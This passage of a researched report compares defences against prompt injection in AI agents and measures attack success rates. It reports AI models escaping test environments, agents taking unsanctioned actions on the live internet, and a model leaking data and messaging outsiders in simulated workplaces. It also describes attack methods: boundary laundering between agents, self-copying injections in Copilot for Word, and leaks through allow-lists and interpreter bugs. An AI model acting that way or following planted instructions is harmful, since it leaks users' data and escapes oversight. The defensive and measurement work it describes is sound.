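send_reply(to=message.sender, body=answer)
```

The program is complete before any code opens the stranger's message. A line about salaries in the message can change the text of `question`, and so what the search looks for, but it can't add another search or change the folder, which the user named.

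A custom interpreter then runs the program and labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label, one for the sources a value came from and one for the readers who may see it. The interpreter also tracks which values the program computed from which others, so it records that `answer` depends on both the stranger's message and the project files.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then returns "allow" or "deny". One policy in the tests lets an agent change a bank password only if the new password came from the user. A policy for email might require every recipient to be a permitted reader of everything in the message. That policy would stop the agent from sending the document to the attacker's address in Bob's notes, because the attacker isn't a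 permitted reader.

The same policy would also block the reply in the program above when there is no attack. The stranger isn't a permitted reader of the project files, yet the user has asked the assistant to answer from them. The labels can't separate a helpful answer from a leak, since both send the same kind of data to the same person. Somebody has to either decide in advance which files may go to customers or approve each reply.

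Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden in a passage that Willison quotes. They write that prompt injection attacks are "not fully solved", partly because users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving actions. Willison adds that such policies make him nervous because he still struggles with Amazon's cloud permissions after two decades in application security.

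The fixed plan's guarantee is also conditional. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer, and its guarantee applies only when the quarantined model controls no part of the sequence of actions. For example, if a program forwards a message to the user's manager when the quarantined model judges it urgent, a stranger can trigger the forwarding by writing a message that sounds urgent. The stranger still can't add an action that the program doesn't contain.

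### What CaMeL stops, and the tasks it loses

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, chat service and travel agency. To test attacks, they plant malicious instructions in the data the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted the benchmark so that a coordinating agent hands out work to specialised agents. The study ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, first without CaMeL and then with CaMeL in every agent but no policies.

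| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL worked the same way. One agent correctly treated text from a web page as untrusted data, but then pasted it into the instructions for another agent, which mistook them for its user's request and planned accordingly. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The guarantee failed for the system as a whole even though each agent kept to its own. Hernan and colleagues warned about this weakness in combined components for STRIDE.

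Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded on any of the five models with this fix in place.

GPT-5.5's result counts against the case for outside controls, because the model did equally well without them. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, and note that participants in a large competition successfully attacked every frontier model it covered. Their caution seems right, and the argument for a fixed plan doesn't depend on any particular set of attacks. Still, for the strongest model, this test could measure only CaMeL's drawbacks and not any security benefit.

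On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the agent had to set its plan before seeing any data. When a search returns nothing, an ordinary agent can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already covers that case.

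Turning on CaMeL's policies further reduces the number of tasks it completes. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on Claude Haiku 4.5, with no attacks, and it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In 22 of the failures the plan didn't do what the user wanted, and in most of the other 26 a policy blocked it. CaMeL completed 28 of the 40 office tasks, which are closest to the email assistant's work, a higher rate than on the other tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on the policies halved the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

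The lowest task-completion figure for CaMeL comes from a paper on a competing system. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The test used an adapted copy of CaMeL, so a well-tuned installation might complete more. CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for the median task.

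Better models should write better plans, which is consistent with the smaller losses of the two strongest models on AssetOpsBench. Better models probably won't help as much with policy refusals, because a policy that blocks a reply based on who may read a file will block that reply however well the model plans.

### Checking the code that does the checking

CaMeL's interpreter is software and can have bugs. Garby and colleagues describe two leaks. In their example, a program first guesses that a customer's bank balance is high, and corrects the guess only if it is wrong. The interpreter relabels a variable only when a line changes it. If the balance is high, no line changes the guess, so it keeps its "public" label and the program can email it to anyone.

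In the other example, CaMeL retries a failed run, and whether a policy blocked that run can depend on a secret. Someone who controls enough retries can learn the secret one bit at a time. Both leaks are probably hard to exploit because an outsider can't write the plan, but they show that the interpreter doesn't enforce everything its policies are meant to express.

Garby and colleagues built a replacement and proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, that labelled data can't escape in such ways. The proof tolerates small leaks through programs that never finish. On the banking tasks, their agent performed about as well as CaMeL did without policies, even though its own checks were always on. Attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 attacked runs. The proof was correct, but in both runs the agent's plan had declared untrusted data trustworthy by misusing an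 operation that the plan's language provides for justified exceptions.

CaMeLoT, the system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a CaMeL plan before it runs. It turns the planned program into a map of possible states, and a model checker then searches every path through the map for violations. This suits rules about the order of events, such as the limit proposed earlier that once the email assistant opens a private file, it must not send a message outside the company until the user approves. If the program lacks the approval step, CaMeLoT can reject it before the assistant opens any file and request a corrected version from the planner.

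In one test, the researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a security operations centre, such as isolating a computer without approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. Most of the rules the researchers chose were ones CaMeL can't express, so the result is weak evidence of how many real mistakes CaMeL would miss. Some facts, such as who can open a shared file at the moment of sending, don't exist until the program runs, so CaMeLoT leaves those to CaMeL.

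### Six design patterns and what each gives up

Many teams won't build a custom interpreter. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs, most of them simpler. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can give reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so they ask which narrower agents are still useful. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

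| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any request the developers did not foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text | Changing course after reading; outside text can still alter what a call contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, which code or another model then combines | Tasks that don't split up by document; a document can still cause a wrong answer about itself |
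| Dual LLM | A privileged model acts and a quarantined model reads | The acting model can't see what it is handling; the reading model's text may be false |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program does not provide for; the contents of a message can still be false |
| Context-minimisation | Code removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | Use of the request's wording in the answer |

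The last pattern is for chatbots whose own users may be attackers, so it doesn't help against attacks in emails from strangers. Map-reduce would suit an email assistant that has to find this month's invoices. A separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, so at worst a malicious file is counted as one.

For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three patterns: plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and dual LLM. They expect these patterns to make the assistant only slightly less useful, since the choice of steps should rarely depend on what a stranger's email contains. CaMeL completed 28 of 40 office tasks, which suggests a larger loss, although weak planning explains some of the failures. A user who asks the assistant to "do what Bob asks in his email" also wants the behaviour that these patterns prevent.

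Separating the parts on a diagram doesn't provide any of this protection. An article from the professional association ISACA recommends dividing an AI application into a model plane and a services plane, each with its own owners and controls. That may clarify who is responsible for what, but the article relies on runtime protection to detect and block prompt injection, which is the kind of safeguard Willison considers inadequate.

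### Lockdown Mode and the scientists' letter

OpenAI has built part of this approach into ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that "deterministically disables" features an attacker could use to get data out. It came first to business, education and healthcare plans and reached personal accounts in June.

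Lockdown Mode restricts the part of the trifecta that lets stolen data leave. ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off the agent mode and the long research mode, stops ChatGPT from fetching web images, and blocks file downloads. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says that malicious instructions can still reach the model through an uploaded file and cause a wrong answer, and that theft remains possible through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features.

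In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay connected. OpenAI advises them not to allow actions that change something outside ChatGPT unless they are confident that no attacker can see the result. A reply to a stranger fails that test because the stranger could be an attacker, so administrators who followed the advice would turn off the email assistant's main function. OpenAI also considers the setting unnecessary for most users. Most people therefore leave a route for data to get out and depend on safeguards that can miss an attack.

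In October 2026, 420 scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Dan Boneh, signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The letter responded to incidents in which AI models escaped weak test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The signatories want anyone who develops, tests or deploys models with hacking skills to disconnect them from the internet by default. They also call for an international body to set containment standards and record failures, and for organisations to report their failures to it.

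The letter concerns what a model does on its own initiative, so it doesn't directly support Willison's position on strangers' emails. The precaution is similar, though. A network block works the same way whether an attacker or the model chose the forbidden connection, but it helps only if someone installs it. Willison discusses a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything.

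The signatories don't think containment is enough. They ask for more research on making models behave predictably, and where a model needs the internet, they want its permitted actions to depend on how well people can predict its behaviour. An email assistant needs a connection, so deciding how much to permit it requires some evidence about how the model behaves. Willison hoped to avoid relying on such evidence.

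### When the rule is wrong, or the harm is within the rules

A deterministic control enforces its rule even when the rule is flawed. Anthropic's Claude chat assistant could open only web addresses permitted by an allow-list, which was meant to stop it from putting private data into an address it had made up. In July 2026 Willison, who had admired the design, reported a researcher's finding that one kind of permitted address let a hostile website learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed that permission.

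This failure differs from a missed detection. A gap in a rule is open to every attacker on every attempt until someone finds it, and a team that treats the control as a guarantee may not be looking for gaps. Once it's found, the developers can reproduce the leak, correct the rule and add a test, as they would for any other bug, and rewording the attack won't reopen the gap.

Harm done through permitted actions is harder to control. Willison describes a July 2026 attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word in which hidden instructions in a source document can alter a user's draft and copy themselves into it. The next person who uses that draft as a source passes them on. Because Copilot is supposed to edit the draft, a permission check does not block these edits. Microsoft had 144 days to address the attack before it became public, and no available mitigation covers all forms of it.

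Attackers can similarly exploit an assistant's access to email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a message in the user's name that asks a colleague to approve a security-sensitive request or ignore an alert. Some designers might let the assistant email colleagues without approval because no data leaves the company, but that rule would not prevent this attack.

Willison still prefers controls outside the model. After Anthropic published strong test results for auto mode, which uses a model to check its coding agent's actions, he said the results would need independent confirmation and that he would work harder on keeping dangerous data and tools out of agents' reach. He endorses security researcher Johann Rehberger's advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment), restrict their network connections and keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox.

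### The email assistant under these controls

A careful version of the assistant could combine several of these controls. It would use the five-line program above, with a planner that reads only the user's request. Code would confine searches to the folder the user named and send replies only to the person who wrote the message. It would also strip links and images from replies, along with invisible characters, where Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injected model can hide stolen data. The assistant would have no tool for deleting mail or changing forwarding rules. The user would approve any reply that draws on files not already marked as suitable for outsiders.

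| What the attacker wants | What code prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The salary spreadsheet | A search outside the folder that the user named | Theft of salary figures that someone has copied into that folder |
| A reply sent to another address | Any recipient other than the original sender | The original sender is the attacker and receives the reply |
| Data hidden in a reply | Invisible characters, links and images | Data in ordinary wording that the user overlooks |
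| Deleted or diverted mail | All of it, because no such tool exists | A summary that leaves out an important message |
| Influence over the user | Nothing | A false summary, a wrong date or bad advice |
| Influence over the person who gets the reply | Nothing, if the reply is plain text | Instructions aimed at that person or at their own AI assistant |

The fourth line of the program needs the most attention because the quarantined model reads the stranger's question together with private files. The model has no tools, but it could still leak the files, since the next line sends the stranger whatever it writes. The team could reduce this risk by making the model choose the question from a fixed list of topics, such as delivery dates or prices, but the system then couldn't handle any question that isn't on the list.

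The approval step has to catch much of the rest. Users at a desk expect to read a draft before it goes out, and doing so takes little effort. Reviewing a draft is far harder on a smartwatch or through a voice interface, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that tired people approve unsafe actions. None of these controls protects the access token in the log, which needs a separate fix.

Nearly all the threats left in the table concern the content of the assistant's reply. Code can control which folder the assistant searches and who receives its reply, but it can't determine whether a sentence is false or whether a figure in the third paragraph should be there. A person or another model has to check that, and either will sometimes get it wrong.

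## The view that attack success should be measured and managed as a rate

Anyone who relies on a fallible model will want to know how often it fails. In July 2026 Anthropic published a test in which professional attackers planted instructions in web pages that its models read. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the instructions in 31.5% of attempts, and its successor, Claude Opus 5, in 3.70%. A reviewer who asks only whether a model is vulnerable would miss this difference, because both models are.

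AI developers and evaluators who favour measurement track the attack success rate because it shows how much a defence helps. A developer can use it to tell whether a month of extra training helped, and a customer can use it to tell whether a detector is worth paying for. Calling a model "vulnerable" doesn't answer either question, because so far every leading model that skilled attackers have spent time on has been vulnerable.

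Lowering the success rate can also make attackers easier to catch. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, so someone who needs 500 emails to steal one file is more conspicuous than someone who needs three. This partly answers Willison's complaint that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade. The higher chance of detection doesn't help when the first email works, or when the attacker sends one email to each of 500 companies.

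Boris Cherny of Anthropic found Opus 5's improved resistance to prompt injection more exciting than any of its other scores. He called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (reposted in Willison, 2026), which treats prompt injection as a quantity to reduce with each release.

### From an attack to a percentage

To measure how often attacks on the email assistant succeed, a team needs scenarios, each with a mailbox, some files, a user request and an attacker's goal. It also needs a set of malicious messages to try (the attack set) and a limit, *k*, on the number of tries the attacker gets (the attempt budget). After each try, a judge (a person, a program or another model) decides whether the attacker succeeded. The team must also define the system it is attacking, including the tools the model can call and the safeguards around it.

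If there are *N* scenarios with *k* attempts each, and *s* counts the successes in a scenario, the same test gives two different rates:

$$\text{attempt rate} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{N \times k} \qquad \text{scenario rate} = \frac{\text{scenarios with } s \ge 1}{N}$$

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the document in which it describes its tests of the model, gives both for three surfaces. A surface is the kind of environment an agent works in, such as a code repository or a web browser. In the computer-use test the model operated ordinary programs through their windows and buttons. These results are for models using extended thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts:

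| Surface | Scenarios and attempts | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03% of attempts, 23 scenarios | 0.56%, 13 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14%, 7 scenarios | 0.54%, 1 scenario | 0.25%, 1 scenario |
| Browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5%, 81 scenarios | 3.70%, 11 scenarios | 0%, 0 scenarios |

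In the coding test, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts on an unprotected Opus 5 succeeded (0.56%), but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). Someone worried about a single malicious file in a repository would care more about the rate per attempt, while someone facing an attacker who can keep trying would care more about the rate per scenario.

An average success rate can also hide differences between scenarios. In the computer-use test, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5%. A company whose work resembles that scenario would badly underestimate its risk if it relied on the average.

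### What moves the number

An attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker has more attempts, and the size of the increase depends on how much the attacker learns between tries. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. The rate rose about tenfold for both models, so a headline rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, *k*.

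The choice of attacks can matter even more. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, which used messages from the older AgentDojo benchmark. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on the same model succeeded within fifteen tries 20.8% of the time. The tasks and the number of attempts allowed also differed, but the attacks came from very different sources. Gray Swan built on a public competition to hijack AI agents, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). For the version in the Opus 5 card, participants attacked leading models in 28 new scenarios, with goals such as stealing data or moving money. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models.

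Any fixed set of test attacks gets easier to resist as developers improve their models. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own prompt injection tests for the same reason. If a team keeps reporting results from an old test, its scores will eventually look good but give little indication of how the system would do against a new attack.

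Results also vary widely by surface. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's July test. If the February test was the same size, the 21.5-point reduction from safeguards reflects a difference of only three scenarios.

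Models can rank differently on different attack surfaces. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. In the July figures, it still did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's attacks, with an attack success rate at fifteen attempts of 2.6%, compared with 5.9% for Sonnet 5. But in the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and only 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5. A buyer who chose Mythos 5 for a browsing agent because of its Gray Swan score would have picked the far more vulnerable model.

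The same setting can lower the attack success rate in one environment and raise it in another. Turning on extended thinking reduced the rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Neither result is a safe basis for guessing the setting's effect on an email assistant.

The rate also depends on the judge, which is easier to overlook. Suppose that in 100 attempts on the email assistant, the model searches for the salary spreadsheet eight times, and three of the resulting replies contain its figures. A judge that counts any forbidden action gives a rate of 8%, and one that counts only stolen data gives 3%. The 3% rate is closer to the harm, but the 8% rate gives earlier warning, because the other five searches might have led to a leak under slightly different conditions. Anthropic's browser test used a program as the judge. A program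 applies the same rule each time, but it can miss a success that its author didn't foresee.

### What a zero with safeguards covers

Anthropic tested two kinds of safeguard. Its "probes" inspect the results that tools return and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Both safeguards are probabilistic, but with auto mode, only one of 1,290 browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded (0.08%). The older model with auto mode did far better than the newer one without it.

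No attack on Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on, and The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on that result. The test covered 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, and an attack with a small true success rate could easily fail every time in a test of that size. The result also applies only to customers who use auto mode. The 3.70% success rate without either safeguard doesn't describe what customers get, because Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the test, always runs with at least the probes. Anthropic left out the setting with probes alone, which some customers have.

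Anthropic expects the two layers of auto mode to fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. That is plausible for an attack that tells an agent to upload a password file, but less convincing for email. A polite question about this year's salary bands and the reply answering it could look like normal correspondence to both layers.

### Comparing one developer with another

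VentureBeat credits Anthropic with separating its results by surface, unlike other developers. Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest to a shared test, since staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta worked on the original competition with two government institutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from a later version of the benchmark with 1,810 attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists the three GPT-5.6 models' results on OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection. The table compares the results from both tests. The two Gray Swan columns show results when the attacker is allowed fifteen attempts, and the last column shows an average success rate.

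| Model | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic's card) | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks (OpenAI's card) | OpenAI's internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – | – |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 0.21% |

Opus 5's 2.0% and GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% don't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack, because Astra's rate comes from a larger set of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol has results on both sets, and its rate is about a third higher on the larger one. Raising Opus 5's rate in the same proportion would give 2.7%, but this assumes that the added attacks work equally well on both companies' models, which nobody has shown.

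Safeguards also complicate the comparison. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. OpenAI's 8.5% is for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. This difference should, if anything, favour OpenAI, so Anthropic's lead may well be real, though its size is much less certain.

OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models rank in the opposite order on the internal test, with Luna best there and worst on Gray Swan's attacks. The internal figures are also much lower, partly because the attacker doesn't get fifteen tries. Someone choosing among the three for an email assistant would pick a different model depending on which of these two respectable tests they used.

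The two tests also show different amounts of progress. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's internal test (OpenAI reports this as a rise in successful defence from 96.23% to 99.79%), but by a factor of about three on Gray Swan's attacks. One possible reason is that OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and uses GPT-Red's evaluations for the internal test. A model could learn to resist GPT-Red's attacks better than it resists attacks in general. For jailbreaks, OpenAI guards against this by taking half of its fixed test prompts from an attacker that it kept out of training.

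Anthropic included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Gray Swan results but warned that the figure isn't directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model while producing the attack set. Some of the 1,130 attacks may exist only because they worked on Gemini. The attacks are less likely to work on a model released after the competition, because people wrote them to beat other models.

PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and checks success with code. PromptArmor advertises higher success rates against leading models than other benchmarks achieve. High rates are good for its business because it works in AI security, while low rates are good for a model developer's business. These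 incentives affect which tests a company builds and which results it puts first, though they don't make a result wrong.

Published rates also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came two months after the Opus 5 card. Anthropic found the new model similar or better on every prompt injection test it reported, but warned that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November, and OpenAI has moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. A customer who switches to any of these models can't assume the older model's rate still applies, since the rates for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 in the browser were so different.

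Comparisons within one table are much safer. Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same scenarios with the same attempt budget, so the drop from 31.5% to 3.70% is good evidence of improvement on that test. Comparing results from separate cards is riskier, even when they come from the same company. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0% in coding and Opus 4.8 had 7.03%, which might mean the model got worse or the attacker got better.

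### A measurement specification for the email assistant

None of the published tests uses this assistant's instructions, tools or files, so its owners need their own test. The specification below is for the careful version of the assistant. Pass-or-fail tests can cover the limits that its code puts on searches and recipients, but the owners need to measure a success rate for the attacks that those limits still allow.

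| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| System | The assistant as deployed; testers record the model version, instructions, tools, temperature and thinking setting |
| Scenarios | 40, with ten for each attacker goal: a private figure appears in a reply; a reply gives a wrong date; a summary omits a message; a reply passes the attacker's instructions to an honest customer |
| Attack set | 15 different attacks per scenario, in an email or a shared file; testers fix the wording before the first run |
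| One attempt | Testers restore the mailbox and files, plant one attack and submit the user's request once |
| Attempt budget | *k* = 15 per scenario, which makes 600 attempts in a run |
| Judge | Code that looks for planted values in the assistant's output; two people check a sample |
| Safeguards | One run with all of them on and one with the injection detector off |
| Harmless work | 100 ordinary requests with no attack |
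| Repeats | Three complete runs of each version, on different days |
| Results | Attempt rate and scenario rate for each goal, with confidence intervals |

Code can do most of the scoring because the team plants an invented figure, such as a salary of 48,317, in each private file and nowhere else. The code counts an attack as successful if that figure appears in a draft, in digits or in words. It would miss "a little over 48,000", so two people read 100 of the drafts in which it found no leak, without knowing which safeguards were on. If they find a leak, the team corrects the code and scores every attempt again. For the other attack goals, the code compares the draft with the contract to detect a wrong date, and searches the summary for a message's reference number to detect an omitted message.

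Testers put each attack directly into the mailbox or folder, bypassing the spam filter, and make sure the user's request requires the assistant to read it. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the model always saw the attack. The rate then measures only how often an attack works once it reaches the model, and a team can measure the spam filter separately.

Each attempt ends at the approval screen, and a draft with a stolen figure counts as a successful attack even though the user might have noticed it. Measuring how often users notice would be useful, but it requires a study with real users. Assuming that they catch some of these drafts would lower the rate without evidence.

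The test includes harmless requests because an assistant that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Twenty of them should involve emails with legitimate instructions, such as a customer's request to "please send the signed contract by Friday". The team records how many tasks the assistant completes and how many safe emails the detector blocks.

It should also score those replies for leaks. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Under its usual policy on asking the user for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra leaked data 4.5% of the time and sent unauthorised messages to outsiders 1.4% of the time. The scenarios were deliberately tricky, so everyday rates are presumably lower.

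To repeat the test, a second team would need the mailboxes, the files, the exact attacks, the judging code and the rule for errors. Under that rule, testers rerun a crashed attempt once, and if it crashes again, they leave it out and report it separately. The first team should withhold ten of the 40 scenarios from the people who tune the safeguards. Otherwise, those people may fix little beyond the failures in the test cases. When the provider offers a new model, testers should rerun the old one alongside it if it is still available.

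Suppose 12 of the 600 attempts in a run succeed, in five of the 40 scenarios. The attempt rate is 2.0% and the scenario rate is 12.5%. If 150 of the attempts aimed to leak private figures and nine of those succeeded, the attempt rate for that goal is 6%. The confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in a limited number of attempts, will be wide for a count as small as nine.

The assistant's chance of a breach depends on how many attackers write to the user and how good they are, so even a precise 2.0% would not measure it. TechRepublic gives a similar caution about OpenAI's figures. The overall rate also counts a leaked salary and a wrong delivery date as one success each, although the leak could cost the company far more.

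## The view that AI risk should be estimated as expected loss

People who come to AI from risk management use the attack success rate to estimate expected loss in money. The owners of the email assistant can then compare risks or decide whether a better detector is worth $500,000 a year.

Estimating expected loss can reverse a ranking of safeguards based on attack success rates. Suppose strangers send the assistant 1,000 emails a year to corrupt a delivery date and 1,000 to extract salaries. A wrong date costs $200 and a leak costs $50,000. A safeguard that lowers the success rate for wrong dates from 4% to 1% saves $6,000 a year, while one that lowers the rate for leaks from 6% to 5% saves $500,000.

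### How FAIR breaks down a loss

Security teams that estimate losses this way often use Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a model that Jack Jones created. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". In its simplest form, for attacks:

$$\text{annual loss} = \text{attacks per year} \times \text{susceptibility} \times \text{loss per successful attack}$$

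Susceptibility is the probability that an attack causes a loss. Analysts can split the number of attacks further into how often someone is in a position to attack and the probability that they do. Anyone who emails the assistant's user is in a position to attack, so these figures are the number of incoming emails and the share that are malicious.

FAIR's method for deriving susceptibility is poorly suited to language models. It compares the attacker's skill, as a percentile of all attackers, with the strength of the controls on the same scale. It therefore assumes that controls that stop everyone up to the 90th percentile always fail against anyone above it. With an LLM, however, an unskilled attacker can succeed through a lucky choice of words, and an expert can fail fifty times. The FAIR Institute lets analysts estimate at whichever level they have data for, so the owners can skip the percentiles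 and use a measured attack success rate.

FAIR also separates the direct cost of an event from the cost of other people's reactions to it, such as fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Those reactions follow only some events. If every leak costs $2,000 to investigate and one in fifty also leads to a $100,000 claim, leaks cost $4,000 on average.

### Ranges instead of red, amber and green

Many organisations instead rate likelihood and impact on a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks (for example, under 10%).

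A grid can give the bigger risk the lower score. Suppose it scores a yearly probability below 10% as 1 and one between 10% and 50% as 2. A loss between $100,000 and $1 million scores 2, and anything larger scores 3. A 45% chance of losing $900,000 then gets 2 × 2 = 4, while a 9% chance of losing $10 million gets 1 × 3 = 3, although the expected losses are $405,000 and $900,000. Cox warns that a grid can be "worse than useless", meaning that it leads to worse decisions than picking at random, where frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is the case for many security risks.

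In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with “Risk Scores”*, Jones accepts ordinal ratings but objects to multiplying them. People also use the scales unevenly. The 2009 eight2late blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* cites a finding by the risk author Douglas Hubbard that 75% of answers on a five-point scale are 3 or 4. According to ISACA's *How FAIR Risk Quantification Enables Information Security Decisions at Swisscom*, the telecoms company's security team couldn't say what "red" or "high" meant.

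AI security still relies on such scores, as the hospital study did. In *MATRA* (2026), a risk assessment method for AI agents, limiting an agent to read-only access to a database lowers one risk from "High (6)" to "Moderate (3)". The scores don't show how much money the change is worth.

Hubbard (2020) also calls the most popular assessment method "worse than useless" in a chapter title of *The Failure of Risk Management*. In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, he and Richard Seiersen recommend replacing each part of the risk matrix with a quantity (chapter "Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk"). The estimator gives a probability instead of a likelihood score, and a range of monetary losses instead of an impact score.

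Such estimates are useful only if the estimator is calibrated, meaning that their 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, which builds on FAIR, describes a calibration exercise by Hubbard. The estimator starts with an absurdly wide range and narrows it. They then imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and winning $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An estimator who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range.

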